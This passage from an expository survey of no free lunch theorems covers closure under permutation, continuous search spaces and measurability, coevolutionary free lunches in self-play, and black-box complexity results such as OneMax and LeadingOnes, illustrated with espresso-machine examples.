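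In *Beyond No Free Lunch*, James Marshall and Thomas Hinton estimate how likely a difference is, rather than how large, for algorithms that revisit points. They treat each repeat as a visit to an extra point whose value must equal the original's, and this constraint breaks closure. Suppose an algorithm makes r repeats, all at points with a value that λ of the |X| points share. The probability that a randomly chosen second algorithm is indistinguishable from it is then at most

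(λ + 1)(λ + 2)…(λ + r) / [(|X| + 1)(|X| + 2)…(|X| + r)]

If 100 settings on the large machine earn a 9, five repeats at those settings lower the limit to about one in 88,000, and twenty lower it to about 6 in 10^20. But two algorithms count as distinguishable here if they differ on at least one measure, so they could be almost certain to differ and still need practically the same number of cups to find a 9.

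### An experiment with recombined benchmarks

Anyone who assembles a benchmark chooses a set of functions, usually without checking whether it is closed under permutation. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) studied all 16 functions from four points to the values 0 and 1. Sroka tested 24 algorithms, one for each fixed order of visiting the points, so none adapted to the values it found. Each run aimed to find a 0 and was scored by its efficiency, (4 − s)/3, where s is the number of evaluations needed, so success on the first try scores 1 and success on the last scores 0.

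The set of 16 functions is closed under permutation, and Sroka found the results on it consistent with a tie. Every search order needs a total of 26 evaluations on the 15 functions that contain a 0, so the exact average efficiency on these is 34/45, or about 0.76.

Sroka then built two more benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same functions. On these, the search orders changed rank in a stable way and fell into clusters with similar results. Using an analysis of variance, Sroka found statistically meaningful shifts in performance. In simulations, the effects of search order appeared to persist in larger spaces and to depend on the class of functions.

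These results don't contradict the theorem. If one added every function to every other, all rearrangements of a given sum would appear equally often, and the 24 orders would tie again. Their averages can differ only if the chosen sums and differences include some arrangements more often than others. Even without such a bias, all the averages can shift together, because recombining functions changes their histograms, which can make the problems easier or harder for every algorithm. The experiment is more useful as a warning that someone who builds benchmark functions out of simpler ones can unintentionally favour certain search orders.

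### Ties between a few chosen algorithms

The sharpened theorem covers all algorithms at once, but researchers often want to compare only two or three. *Focused no free lunch theorems* (Whitley and Rowe, 2008) showed that a few chosen algorithms can tie on a *focus set* much smaller than the closure.

For two algorithms, A and B, one can build such a set as a chain. The chain can start with any function. Each next function is the one on which B produces the list that A produced on the current function, and the chain ends when it returns to its start. For example, A could sweep the small machine in the order a, b, c, and B could sweep it in the order c, b, a. On 001, A produces the list 0, 0, 1, which B produces on 100. On 100, A produces 1, 0, 0, which B produces on 001, so the chain is complete. The two sweeps tie on these two functions, although their closure under permutation also contains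 010. An algorithm that visits b, then a, then c doesn't tie with them, because it needs five evaluations in total to find the 1s and each sweep needs four.

The two sweeps can tie even when another algorithm beats both, as a larger example shows. Suppose the owner knows that the coffee never gets worse in one direction along the dial, but not which direction. Six functions are possible: 000, 001, 011, 111, 100 and 110. Across the five with any good coffee, each sweep needs a total of eight evaluations to find it. An algorithm that tries a and then c needs only seven, because if a is bad and any position is good, c must be good.

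Whitley and Watson are troubled by the pairing of a local search that moves to the best neighbour with one that moves to the worst. They call it a "nagging question" why everyone considers the first method reasonable and the second unreasonable, and they know of no good formal answer. Closure under permutation can't provide one, because it doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

Joyce and Herrmann later held the performance measures fixed as well as the algorithms, which can make the set smaller still. McDermott argues that these refinements have no more practical significance than the sharpened theorem. That theorem already guaranteed that a favourite algorithm loses to random search on some problems, and the refinements place those problems within a smaller set. As of 2019, McDermott knew of no case in which anyone had shown that people wanted to solve those problems.

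## Continuous and infinite search spaces

Suppose an espresso machine has a dial that turns smoothly, as many real dials do, so its settings are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and each setting's mark can be any real number. The counting proof fails here because infinitely many functions can't all have the same positive probability without the total exceeding 1. They can all have probability zero, like the exact points where a dart might land, but then "all functions equally likely" doesn't specify a single prior.

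People also expect the functions on such a dial to be continuous, which means that a small enough turn keeps the change in taste below any chosen amount. This links the values at neighbouring settings, much as the limits on steepness did in the last section.

### A Brownian path

Brownian motion, a model of a particle jostled at random, is the standard example of a random continuous function. A Brownian path starts at 0, and its value at time t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √t. Suppose a searcher wants a value above 1. At time 1 the target is one standard deviation above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is about 16%. At time 0.25 the target is two standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is about 2%. Two algorithms that differ only in their first point therefore perform differently.

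An algorithm can also do better by using the first value it finds to choose the next point. Between two known points, the expected value of the path lies on the straight line joining them, and the uncertainty is greatest halfway along. If the algorithm finds a value of 0.9 at time 1, the chance of exceeding 1 on the next evaluation is 26% at time 0.9 but only 7% at time 1/3. If the value at time 1 is −1, the chance at time 0.9 is about one in eight billion, and the best choice is time 1/3, with a chance of 0.2%.

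This shows only that one prior breaks the tie, and finite spaces have such priors too. The harder question is whether *any* prior on a continuous space makes all algorithms tie. The titles of Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud's *Continuous lunches are free!* (2007) and Michael Vose's *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (2015) give opposite answers.

### Noise and constants

Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) give the clearest definition for the continuous case in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*. They treat the objective as a random function f on the interval from 0 to 1. The function has the no free lunch property if, for any two non-repeating algorithms, any number of evaluations and any performance measure, both algorithms' scores have the same probability distribution. Because this must hold for every measure, the sequences of values that the two algorithms observe must also have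 the same distribution.

This condition requires the value to have the same distribution at every setting, because different algorithms can start at different settings. This requirement alone excludes the Brownian path. The values at every pair of distinct settings must also have the same joint distribution, so values at two very close settings must be exactly as correlated as values at opposite ends of the range.

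Alabert and colleagues give two kinds of random function that pass. The first is pure noise, with an independent draw from the same distribution at every setting. The second is a constant whose value is not known in advance. Neither is much use as a model of a search problem. The constant function has the same value at every setting, so there is nothing to find. If the noise is drawn from a normal distribution, the function almost surely has no upper bound and so no best setting. If the draws are uniform between two limits, the function's values come arbitrarily close to the upper limit but have probability zero of reaching it.

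Noise causes no difficulty on a *countably* infinite space, one whose points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A fair coin toss for each setting defines a valid prior, and every non-repeating algorithm gets a sequence of fair tosses. Auger and Teytaud found that the natural extension of the theorem fails on countable spaces, but that all search methods still perform equally well under some non-trivial distributions. They concluded that no free lunch does not hold on continuous spaces. The noise example seems to contradict this conclusion but doesn't, because of an assumption called *measurability*.

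### What measurability rules out

A function on the dial is measurable if, for any level, the settings with values above that level have a definite total length. Continuous functions are measurable, and so is practically any function given by an ordinary formula. For a random function, the corresponding condition treats the value as depending jointly on the setting and on chance. This condition lets us average the function over a stretch of the dial.

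Independent noise on a continuous dial can't meet this condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each setting makes good coffee (1) or bad coffee (0). If the dial has 1,000 positions, the share of good ones in a tenth of its range has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50%. With a million positions, this falls to 0.16 points. On a continuous dial, every stretch, however short, would average exactly one half. A measurable function with that property must equal one half at almost every setting, which is impossible here because each value is 0 or 1. Alabert and colleagues prove more generally that if a random function is measurable and its values are independent, then its value at almost every setting is fixed in advance.

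Their main theorem does not assume independence. If a random function is measurable, has finite variance and has the no free lunch property, then its values at any two settings are equal with probability 1. The proof subtracts the mean and rescales so that every value has a variance of 1. By the no free lunch property, every pair of settings then has the same correlation. Measurability implies that, on average over the dial, values at two settings become almost identical as the distance between them shrinks, so their correlation approaches 1. Since the correlation is the same at every distance, it must be 1 everywhere.

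The finite-variance condition doesn't limit the result much. Replacing each value with its arctangent puts all values in a bounded range, where the variance is always finite. The replacement also keeps distinct values distinct and in the same order, so it doesn't affect whether algorithms tie.

The theorem allows one exception to the requirement that the function be flat. Suppose a single setting, picked at random from the whole dial, makes good coffee and all others make bad coffee. Each setting has probability zero of being the good one, so with probability 1, every algorithm finds only bad coffee in any finite number of cups. The function isn't constant, but no search would reveal the difference. If the function must also be continuous, this exception disappears and only constant functions remain.

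Most people judge an optimization algorithm by the best value it has found so far. Alabert and colleagues point out that requiring algorithms to tie only on that measure is a weaker condition, and they leave open whether their theorem still holds under it. For measurable functions it does, by a short argument. Evaluations at two points very close together usually give nearly the same value, so the better of the two is hardly better than either alone. If all algorithms tied on the best of two values, the better of *any* two values would have the same distribution as a single value. Since the better value is never below the first, it would have to equal the first with probability 1, and the second by the same reasoning, so all the values would be equal.

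### Where the papers disagree

Auger and Teytaud define a tie in nearly the same way as Alabert and colleagues, and both groups reach a negative result for measurable functions. Auger and Teytaud's definition also requires what they call a "proper median", which excludes the constant case, so they find no ties at all, while Alabert and colleagues find trivial ones. Alabert and colleagues consider Auger and Teytaud's earlier theorem correct but its proof incomplete, saying that the pair at one point confuse the randomness of the function with any randomness in the algorithm.

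Lockett's (2012) doctoral thesis, *General-Purpose Optimization through Information Maximization*, raises a more serious objection. It also defines a prior as a probability distribution over functions, but specifies it only through the joint distributions of values at finitely many points, and does not require the functions to be measurable on the search space. In what Lockett calls the strong form of no free lunch, the values at the first m distinct points have the same distribution for any two algorithms that eventually visit at least m distinct points. The Kolmogorov extension theorem guarantees that the noise prior exists on a space of any size, so under this definition a continuous space can have a non-trivial tie.

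Lockett argues that Auger and Teytaud made a "fatal error" by requiring uncountably many values to be independent at once, when a search depends on only finitely many. The point about finitely many values fairly describes what a search can observe, but it doesn't refute a theorem about measurable functions.

Lockett's thesis contains two mistakes. It claims that a tie forces the values to be independent, but a constant function whose value is unknown is a counterexample. It also suggests that the values could be independent even if the functions were continuous. Continuity makes the values converge at settings that approach a point, such as those at distances of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, whereas independent draws from the same distribution don't converge unless every draw gives the same number. Neither mistake affects Lockett's practical conclusion. Like Alabert's group, Lockett regards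 the conditions for a tie as too unrealistic to describe practical problems.

### A version without probability

Rowe and colleagues had already removed probability from the theorem in 2009 by treating no free lunch as a symmetry of a set of functions. As in their finite proof, two algorithms tie if they produce the same collection of value lists, but the search space and the set of values can be any size.

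Infinite spaces need one extra condition. An algorithm that tries all the odd-numbered settings before any even-numbered one never reaches setting 2 in a finite number of steps. Rowe and colleagues let the search continue beyond every finite step by using ordinal numbers, which extend counting past infinity. They call an algorithm *efficient* if it always covers the space in the shortest possible sequence. They prove that all efficient algorithms perform equally well on a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. If performance is measured over only a fixed, finite number of evaluations of an infinite space, all algorithms perform equally well on such a set, whether or not they are efficient.

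They accept Auger and Teytaud's conclusion for the probabilistic version, but argue that it reflects a failure of the probabilistic framework more than an absence of symmetry. Vose, one of the three authors, later showed that if a set of measurable functions on the interval is closed under permutation, every function in it is constant except on a set of points with total length zero. To see why, suppose some function in the set takes high values on one part of the interval and low values on another, and both parts have positive length. A permutation can scatter the high values over a set of points so irregular that it has no definite length. The permuted function isn't measurable, so the set was not closed under permutation.

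The two approaches give different results even where measurability isn't at issue. In an example from Alabert and colleagues, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each setting makes good coffee, except at one setting, where the probability of good coffee is only 1/3. The possible functions still form a closed set, but an algorithm that starts at the biased setting is less likely to find good coffee on its first try than one that starts elsewhere.

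| Random function on the dial | Measurable? | Set closed under permutation? | Do all algorithms tie in probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin toss at every setting | no | yes | yes |
| The same, with one biased setting | no | yes | no |
| Unknown constant | yes | yes | yes |
| One good setting at a random place | yes | yes | yes |
| Brownian path | yes | no | no |

On a finite space, the obvious choice is to weight all functions in a symmetric set equally, which gives every algorithm the same average performance. An infinite set has no such default weighting, and counting its members doesn't supply one. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, so two infinite collections can be the same size without being equally likely. The set-theoretic theorem is therefore correct but of little use for choosing an algorithm until someone adds a prior.

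Vose calls measurability an "artificial constraint". This is reasonable as a remark about symmetry, since permutations need not preserve lengths or neighbours, but it is much less convincing for optimization. If a function isn't measurable, the fraction of the dial that makes good coffee may be undefined, and it is hard to think of a machine for which that would be true. Alabert and colleagues defend assuming measurability as natural for anyone who treats the continuum as an ordered line with distances and lengths, rather than just a very large set of points.

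### Computers and finite precision

A common reply is that computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so a program that searches a "continuous" range is really searching a finite set, and the original theorem applies.

Alabert and colleagues answer that programs can now work in arbitrary precision, so a program could evaluate the function at any number with finitely many non-zero bits. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because these numbers are countable, and on a countable space all search algorithms can still tie when independent coin tosses set the function's values. Any particular computer also has finite memory, so it can search only a finite space.

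The reply fails because, even on a finite space, whether algorithms tie depends on the prior. If a computer samples a Brownian path at 1,000 points, a value above 1 is still far more likely at the last point than at the 250th, so the algorithms don't tie.

The reply is partly right, though, because a free lunch on a continuous space may be too small to matter. Suppose the dial is divided into a trillion equal cells, and a coin toss for each cell decides whether all its settings make good coffee or bad. This random function is measurable and not constant, so the algorithms don't tie. But an algorithm does worse than the others only if it wastes cups by tasting the same cell twice, and someone who picks twenty settings at random has about a one in five billion chance of doing so. Adding a narrow ramp between neighbouring cells would make the function continuous and change almost nothing. Continuity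 helps a searcher much only if values stay similar over distances comparable to the gaps between the points they can try.

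## Competitive search and self-play, where some methods win on average

The tie on finite spaces depends on measuring performance using only values that the algorithm has seen. Competitive games often violate this condition. The designers of a checkers program can test it against thousands of opponents, but they care about how it will do against the next one, who may find a reply that nobody has tried. In 2005, Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* showed that some ways of preparing for such a contest beat others even when results are averaged over all possible games.

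Their main case is *self-play*. The designer controls both sides during training and uses the results to pick a champion, which then faces an opponent the designer doesn't control. The word "coevolutionary" comes from evolutionary algorithms in which candidates and opponents evolve against each other. The contest can be something other than a conventional game. For example, the candidates could be sorting programs and the opponents could be lists to sort.

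Each evaluation pairs a move with a reply and returns a payoff. A "move" can be a complete strategy, such as a whole checkers program, so that one evaluation is an entire game. The pairs make up the search space, and the payoff is the objective function. The designer decides which pairs to test and which move to name as champion. The champion's score is its worst payoff over all possible replies, so the designer wants the move whose worst payoff is highest, which game theorists call the *maximin* criterion.

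### Sixteen games and two tests

The smallest interesting case has two moves, two replies, and payoffs of 0 (a loss) or 1 (a win). There are four pairs of a move and a reply, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible games, all equally likely. The designer may test two pairs and must then name one move as champion. The champion succeeds if it wins against both replies.

Both plans below start by testing move 1 against reply 1. If move 1 wins, the *staying* plan tests it against reply 2, while the *switching* plan tests move 2 against reply 1.

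| First test | Second test | Games | Best champion | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Staying: win | 4 | Move 1 | 4 |
| Win | Staying: loss | 4 | Move 2 | 1 |
| Win | Switching: win | 4 | Either | 2 |
| Win | Switching: loss | 4 | Move 1 | 2 |
| Loss | Either result | 8 | Move 2 | 2 |

If the first test is a loss, move 1 can't succeed, so the champion has to be move 2. Move 2 wins against both replies in 2 of these 8 games, and the second test can't improve on that. The plans differ only after a win, when staying succeeds in 5 of the 8 games and switching in 4. In total, staying succeeds in 7 of the 16 games and switching in 6. A designer who tested nothing would succeed in 4.

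Only seven of the sixteen games contain a move that wins against both replies, so no plan could do better than 7/16. Staying finds such a move whenever one exists. If the switching designer chooses move 1 when both moves pass their single test, switching misses only one of the seven, the game in which move 1 loses to reply 2 and move 2 wins against both replies.

### Where the ties survive

The counting proof still applies to the training results. Under either plan, the sequences win–win, win–loss, loss–win and loss–loss each occur in four of the sixteen games. Any score computed from the payoffs alone, such as the number of training games won, therefore has the same average under both plans. A designer who judged training methods by their win rate in training would not notice the difference between the plans.

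The plans differ in whether the wins come from one move or both. Two wins by the same move prove that it is safe, but if each move wins once, either still has an even chance of losing to the untried reply. The counting proof doesn't cover this because the champion's score depends on payoffs missing from the record.

Wolpert and Macready attribute the failure to uneven weighting, since weighting all payoff functions equally doesn't weight all lists of worst payoffs equally. In the small example, nine games have no safe move, three have only move 1, three have only move 2, and one has both. This uneven weighting doesn't fully explain the failure, because the methods would still tie if a single test revealed a move's worst payoff. The worst payoffs of different moves are independent and follow the same distribution, which is enough for a tie even when the weights are uneven. The tie breaks because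 several tests of the same move together give information about a single score.

The designer can also save tests. Suppose move 1's worst payoff is known, and move 2 has already done worse against some reply. Trying more replies can lower a move's worst payoff but never raise it, so further tests of move 2 are wasted, as the paper points out. The designer knows this from how the contest is scored, so it holds in every game, even if the payoffs have no pattern. Branch and bound discards partial tours for a similar reason.

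The choice of champion breaks the tie even more easily. Suppose two designers run identical tests, after which one names the move with the highest expected worst payoff and the other the move with the lowest. The first designer does better on average over all games, unless the tests never separate the moves. To work out these expectations, suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each move has l possible replies. If a move has faced k of them and its worst payoff so far is r, its expected worst payoff is

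[1 − (1 − r)^(l−k+1)] / (l − k + 1)

If the opponent has ten possible replies, a move tested against nine of them, with a lowest payoff of 0.3, has an expected worst payoff of 0.255. A move tested against only one reply, with a payoff of 0.9, has an expected worst payoff of only 0.1. The second move is therefore the worse choice, even though its lowest observed payoff is higher.

Service (2008) observed in *Co-optimization* that free lunches of this kind are easy to construct. Suppose two designers see the complete table of payoffs, and one always picks a best move while the other never does. The first wins whatever testing method was used. Service therefore held the champion rule fixed and asked only whether some ways of testing give it more useful information than others. The 16-game example meets this stricter standard, since both designers choose the best champion their results allow.

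According to Wolpert and Macready, methods still mostly tie on average in biology, because nobody picks a champion in nature and enters it in a final contest. They treat the current strategies and population sizes as the point being evaluated, and the laws that produce the next population sizes as the function. If the same state never recurs, the ordinary theorem applies to any score computed from the history of those sizes. It does not cover questions about the future, such as which organism would survive a later upheaval in its ecosystem. The tie is also an average over all conceivable laws of population change, so a biologist can learn little from it about how rules of mutation or mating perform under the actual laws.

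### The size of the advantage

Wolpert and Macready also compare testing plans in larger games, with l moves, l replies to each, l tests, and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst of l random payoffs averages 1/(l + 1), which is what a designer can expect without testing anything. (The paper's summary gives this figure for random testing, but the derivation assumes no tests at all.)

One plan tests every reply to a single move. The designer keeps that move if its worst payoff is above 1/(l + 1) and otherwise picks an untested one. The expected result is

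(1/(l + 1)) × [1 + (l/(l + 1))^(l+1)]

The other plan tests each move against one reply and picks the move with the best result. This gives very nearly 1/l unless l is small.

| Moves, replies and tests (l) | No tests | One reply to every move | Every reply to one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0135 |

Testing one move thoroughly is better at every size. Its relative gain over no testing approaches 1/e, about 37%, while the relative gain from testing every move once approaches zero. Both gains become tiny in absolute terms. With a hundred replies, the thorough designer's champion has an expected worst payoff of only about 0.01.

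Wolpert and Macready overstate the result in their introduction, where they describe some self-play algorithms as superior "for all problems". The staying plan matches or beats the switching plan in each of the sixteen small games, but in the paper's own simulations of larger games, the thorough plan did at least as well as the other in only about 62% to 74% of cases, depending on l. It loses, for example, when it settles for an acceptable first move and the other plan happens to find an excellent one.

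The advantage also depends on the opponent's strength. Maximin scoring assumes an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. If the opponent replies at random, a move's score is its average payoff, and both plans score 5/8 in the 16-game example. With four moves, four replies, four tests and payoffs of 0 or 1, the maximin ranking reverses against a random opponent, and testing each move once averages 39/64 while testing one move four times averages 38/64.

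The choice of champion is less sensitive to how much the opponent knows. Wolpert and Macready consider opponents who know only a quarter, half or three quarters of the payoffs. In their example, one move has done well in its only test and the other has done badly. Choosing the first as champion is better by the same margin at every level of knowledge.

### Other contests and several objectives

After 2005 it remained unclear which kinds of competitive search have free lunches. In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) proposed sorting them by *solution concept*, the kind of answer the search is looking for. A designer might want the best worst case, the best average, or a pair of strategies that neither player would change alone. They test whether, for any two algorithms, the games can be paired so that one algorithm's result on each game looks the same as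 the other algorithm's result on the paired game. They also found another free lunch, but left the size of these advantages for later work in Service's thesis.

*Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2009) added another case. In *Pareto coevolution*, each test counts as a separate objective, and one candidate *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Traditional multi-objective methods evaluate each candidate on every objective, but here the designer can run one test at a time. The paper gives an explicit algorithm that does better on average than all traditional multi-objective algorithms in this setting. The algorithm relies on certificates, which are sets of results that are enough to settle a comparison. If each of two candidates has beaten the other on some test, neither can dominate, whatever the remaining tests show.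 With a hundred tests, comparing two candidates might therefore take four evaluations instead of two hundred.

Ordinary multi-objective search doesn't have this advantage. Suppose the owner of an espresso machine wants both good coffee and low electricity use. The *Pareto front* is the set of trade-offs where improving one goal would worsen the other. Corne and Knowles proved that all algorithms have the same average performance over all problems that share a given Pareto front, so knowing the front's exact shape doesn't help the owner choose an algorithm. This result assumes a measure that scores each algorithm separately. Researchers in this field often use measures that compare two algorithms' results directly, and Corne and Knowles's "Free Leftovers" theorem extends the head-to-head distinctions between algorithms with equal averages to these measures.

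Archives provide another exception. A multi-objective program often has room to keep only some of the trade-offs it finds, and its user sees only those. Suppose two programs have tried the same three settings and can keep two. The first discards a dominated setting if there is one, and the second discards one at random. The first program's archive is better on average over all problems, even though both programs saw the same values. Service likens the champion rule to an archive of this kind. In both cases, one method can beat another on average because the score depends on what the program does with its sample as well as on the sample itself.

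Wolpert and Macready also mention *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants the largest total. The theorem doesn't apply because the gambler can return to the same machine and the payouts vary. If every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a machine that paid out on its first try has a 2/3 chance of paying out again, compared with 1/2 for an untried machine, so staying with it is better than switching.

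### Chess, Go and power lines

These results don't explain why self-play works so well in practice. The formula gives an expected worst payoff of at most 1/(l − k + 1), so in a patternless game, m tests can raise the champion's expected worst payoff by a fraction of at most m/(l − m + 1). This gain is negligible unless the designer can test a large share of the replies to some move.

Real contests are rarely that small. Service used coevolution and related methods to place flow-control devices in a simulated power network with 41 lines. Any combination of lines could fail, giving about 2.2 trillion possible faults, and each run had 1.35 million evaluations. If the payoffs had been patternless, the gain from the free lunch would have been limited to less than one part in a million. Yet the placements found by ordinary coevolution met 94.1% of demand on average when one or two lines failed,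 compared with 88.7% for random placements and 85.4% with no devices. The random placements are a weak baseline because nobody had selected the best of them, but the improvement is still far larger than that limit. A network has structure, so a device that helps with one fault is likely to help with similar ones.

In chess, a complete strategy specifies a move for every position that could arise, and White has more than 10^27 strategies for the first two moves alone. No program can test even one complete strategy against every possible series of replies. Systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, succeed because results in one position carry information about others. Many strategies lead to the same positions, similar positions often have similar best moves, and a neural network can learn these regularities. AlphaZero also had the rules of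 each game, so it could look ahead through positions it had never played, which a black-box searcher could not do.

Wolpert lists coevolution among the known free lunches, but holds that any search method performs well to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on. Self-play fits chess and Go in this sense, though imperfectly, since self-play programs often do badly against opponents whose style is very different from anything in their training.

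## Black-box complexity: how many evaluations a problem class needs

People who write a program to play chess or plan delivery routes know what kind of problem it will face, even if they don't know the particular position or map. An average over all functions is of little use to them. They need to know the minimum number of evaluations their kind of problem requires, and how close their program comes to it. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) built a theory around this question in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*. Five years earlier, they had objected that the no free lunch scenario does not model real optimization.

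In their framework, the algorithm knows the class F of functions but not which member is inside the box. The *black-box complexity* of F is the expected number of evaluations that the best black-box algorithm needs on the hardest function of the class:

min over A of ( max over f in F of E[T(A, f)] )

Here T(A, f) counts the evaluations up to and including the first one at an optimal point, whether or not the algorithm can verify that the point is optimal. Because the definition uses the hardest function, it requires no prior over problems.

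Three of the small espresso machines make good coffee at only one position, which is different for each machine. An algorithm that tries the positions in a fixed order needs three evaluations on one of these machines. An algorithm that picks the order at random needs two on average, whichever machine it gets, so randomness lowers the worst-case expected number of evaluations from three to two.

A class with only one function has black-box complexity 1, because one of the allowed algorithms evaluates the optimum first. Black-box complexity can therefore measure how hard a class is, but not how hard a single function is.

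### Yao's principle and the hidden optimum

To prove that no algorithm beats two evaluations on the three machines, one has to rule out every possible randomised algorithm. The usual tool is a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. For any prior over F, the average number of evaluations that the best *deterministic* algorithm needs is a lower bound on the worst case of every randomised algorithm.

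Running a randomised algorithm is equivalent to choosing a deterministic one at random and running it. Its average number of evaluations under the prior is therefore a weighted average of the deterministic algorithms' averages, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The expected number of evaluations it needs on the hardest function is at least as high as its average under the prior.

The prior is used only to prove the bound, so it doesn't have to be realistic. No free lunch results are useful here because if all non-repeating algorithms perform equally well under some prior, the bound can be calculated from any one of them. On the three machines, they all average two evaluations, so the complexity is exactly two.

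The same argument applies to the standard hard case, the needle in a haystack, in which one string of n bits has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. All non-repeating algorithms have the same mean hitting time, (2^n + 1)/2, and trying the strings in random order achieves this mean on every function in the class. For 100 bits, that is about 6 × 10^29 evaluations, which would take about 20 trillion years on average at a billion evaluations a second. The class of all functions contains these functions, so its complexity is the same.

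Some classes with far more visible structure are just as hard. In a *trap* function, a string's value is the number of 1s it contains, except that one hidden string has a higher value than any other. The searcher already knows the value of every other string, so evaluating one only rules it out as the hidden string. Droste and colleagues show that the complexity is again (2^n + 1)/2.

They also show that a function with only one peak can still be slow to search. In their last construction, a long random path starts at the string of all 1s, and the value rises by one at each step along it. Everywhere else, the value is the number of 1s, which leads the searcher to the start of the path but doesn't show where the path goes. The searcher can take hardly any shortcuts, and the path can be exponentially long. Igel and Toussaint showed that limiting the number of peaks can make some algorithms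 better than others, but even the best may be too slow to be practical.

Even a textbook problem can become a search for a hidden optimum if the black box returns too little information. With a map, a route planner can easily find the shortest routes from one town to all the others. But if the box returns only the total length of a set of routes, and every set but one includes an impassable road, then every wrong answer has the same infinite length. If the box instead returns the distance to each town separately, the complexity falls to the order of the number of towns.

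### OneMax and LeadingOnes

*OneMax* is a code-breaking game, like Mastermind with two colours. The box contains a hidden string of n bits, and the value of a guess is the number of positions at which it matches that string. Identifying the string takes n bits of information. Each answer is one of n + 1 numbers, so it supplies at most log₂(n + 1) bits. The lower bound is therefore about n/log₂ n evaluations. For 1,000 bits, the exact version of the argument gives at least 100.

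Changing one bit at a time and keeping the improvements takes at most 1,001 evaluations. Random guessing takes fewer if the searcher works out which candidate strings are consistent with all the scores. A typical wrong candidate differs from the hidden string at about 500 positions. A random guess gets the same score against both only if it matches the hidden string at exactly half of those positions, which happens about one time in 28. Each guess therefore leaves about one in 28 of the typical candidates, and roughly 210 guesses reduce 2^1000 candidates to one. Candidates that differ from the hidden string at only a few positions survive more often, but there are far fewer of them.

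In general, this method takes about 2n/log₂ n evaluations, so the complexity of OneMax is of order n/log n. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, traces these bounds to work on coin-weighing puzzles in the early 1960s, including a 1963 paper by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. Theoretical computer scientists had long studied the same quantity as *randomized query complexity*. According to *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011), researchers on search heuristics had apparently overlooked this connection.

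More informative values can make a problem almost trivial. If a match at the first position is worth 1, at the second 2, at the third 4 and so on, the value of a single guess reveals the entire hidden string, so the second guess is correct. If an unknown increasing function transforms these values, only their order is informative, and the complexity rises to at least order n/log n.

In *LeadingOnes*, the value is the number of matches before the first mismatch. When the searcher knows the order in which the box checks the positions, a value of 7 means that the first seven bits are right and the eighth is wrong. The searcher corrects the eighth bit and guesses the later ones at random. Each evaluation gains about two bits, the corrected one and on average one lucky guess, so the search takes about n/2 evaluations.

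The harder and more widely studied version also hides the order of the positions. A searcher who has already located the first seven can find the eighth by repeated halving. They flip half of the remaining bits, and if the value rises, the eighth was among those flipped. This takes about log₂ n evaluations per position, or n log₂ n in total. A more intricate randomised method needs only order n log log n, which Doerr reports as the exact order of the complexity. Deterministic algorithms need order n log n. The advantage of randomness can be much larger in other models. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives a class of yes-or-no search problems on which deterministic black-box algorithms can require exponentially more work than a randomised one that accepts a small chance of error.

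### Unbiased search

Popular heuristics need far more evaluations than these bounds. A simple evolutionary algorithm needs order n log n evaluations on OneMax and order n² on LeadingOnes. The gap exists partly because the model allows specialised algorithms. Guessing at random and eliminating candidates works well on OneMax because it uses the exact rule for calculating the box's values, which a general-purpose program doesn't have.

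Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, proposed a narrower model that fits such programs better. The first string is random, and the algorithm makes each new string by varying earlier ones. The variation must be *unbiased*, meaning it treats all positions alike and treats 0s and 1s alike. Mutation is a *unary* operator because it uses one earlier string, while crossover combines two.

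This symmetry is much weaker than the one behind the no free lunch theorems, which allows every relabelling of the points. The unbiased model allows only relabellings that preserve the number of positions at which any two strings differ. For three-bit strings, 48 of the 40,320 possible relabellings do this.

A one-parent unbiased operator can choose how many bits to flip but not which ones. If k of the n bits are still wrong on OneMax, flipping a random bit corrects one of them with probability k/n, so the next improvement takes n/k evaluations on average. Adding these up from a random start gives about 6,800 evaluations for 1,000 bits. The total grows on the order of n log n, and no unbiased algorithm with one-parent operators can achieve a lower order.

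| Class of functions | Any black-box algorithm | Unbiased, one parent |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden optimum | (2^n + 1)/2 | at least (2^n + 1)/2 |
| OneMax | order n/log n | order n log n |
| LeadingOnes, hidden order | order n log log n | order n² |

The restricted model can also be used to study single functions. Doerr points out that an algorithm of this kind may need order n log n evaluations even if the location of the optimum is known, because it cannot move there directly.

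Researchers have also worked out the constants for LeadingOnes. According to *On the Runtime Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristics* (2026), flipping one random bit at a time takes n²/2 evaluations, and the best unbiased algorithm that keeps one string and makes one new string at a time takes about 0.388n². Some methods that combine several strings need fewer than order n² evaluations. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) presents a genetic algorithm that uses an idea from the theory of LeadingOnes and repeatedly crosses a weaker string with a stronger one. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was by far the fastest on LeadingOnes but not generally the best on other benchmarks.

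### Sorting and machine-designed algorithms

Sorting shows how much a restriction on the algorithm can increase the number of evaluations needed. Suppose the black box returns only the number of *inversions* in a list, the pairs of items in the wrong order. Moving the first item to the end removes one inversion for each smaller item and adds one for each larger item, so the change in the total gives that item's rank. Droste and colleagues use this to sort n items in at most n + 1 evaluations, and prove that about n/2 are necessary.

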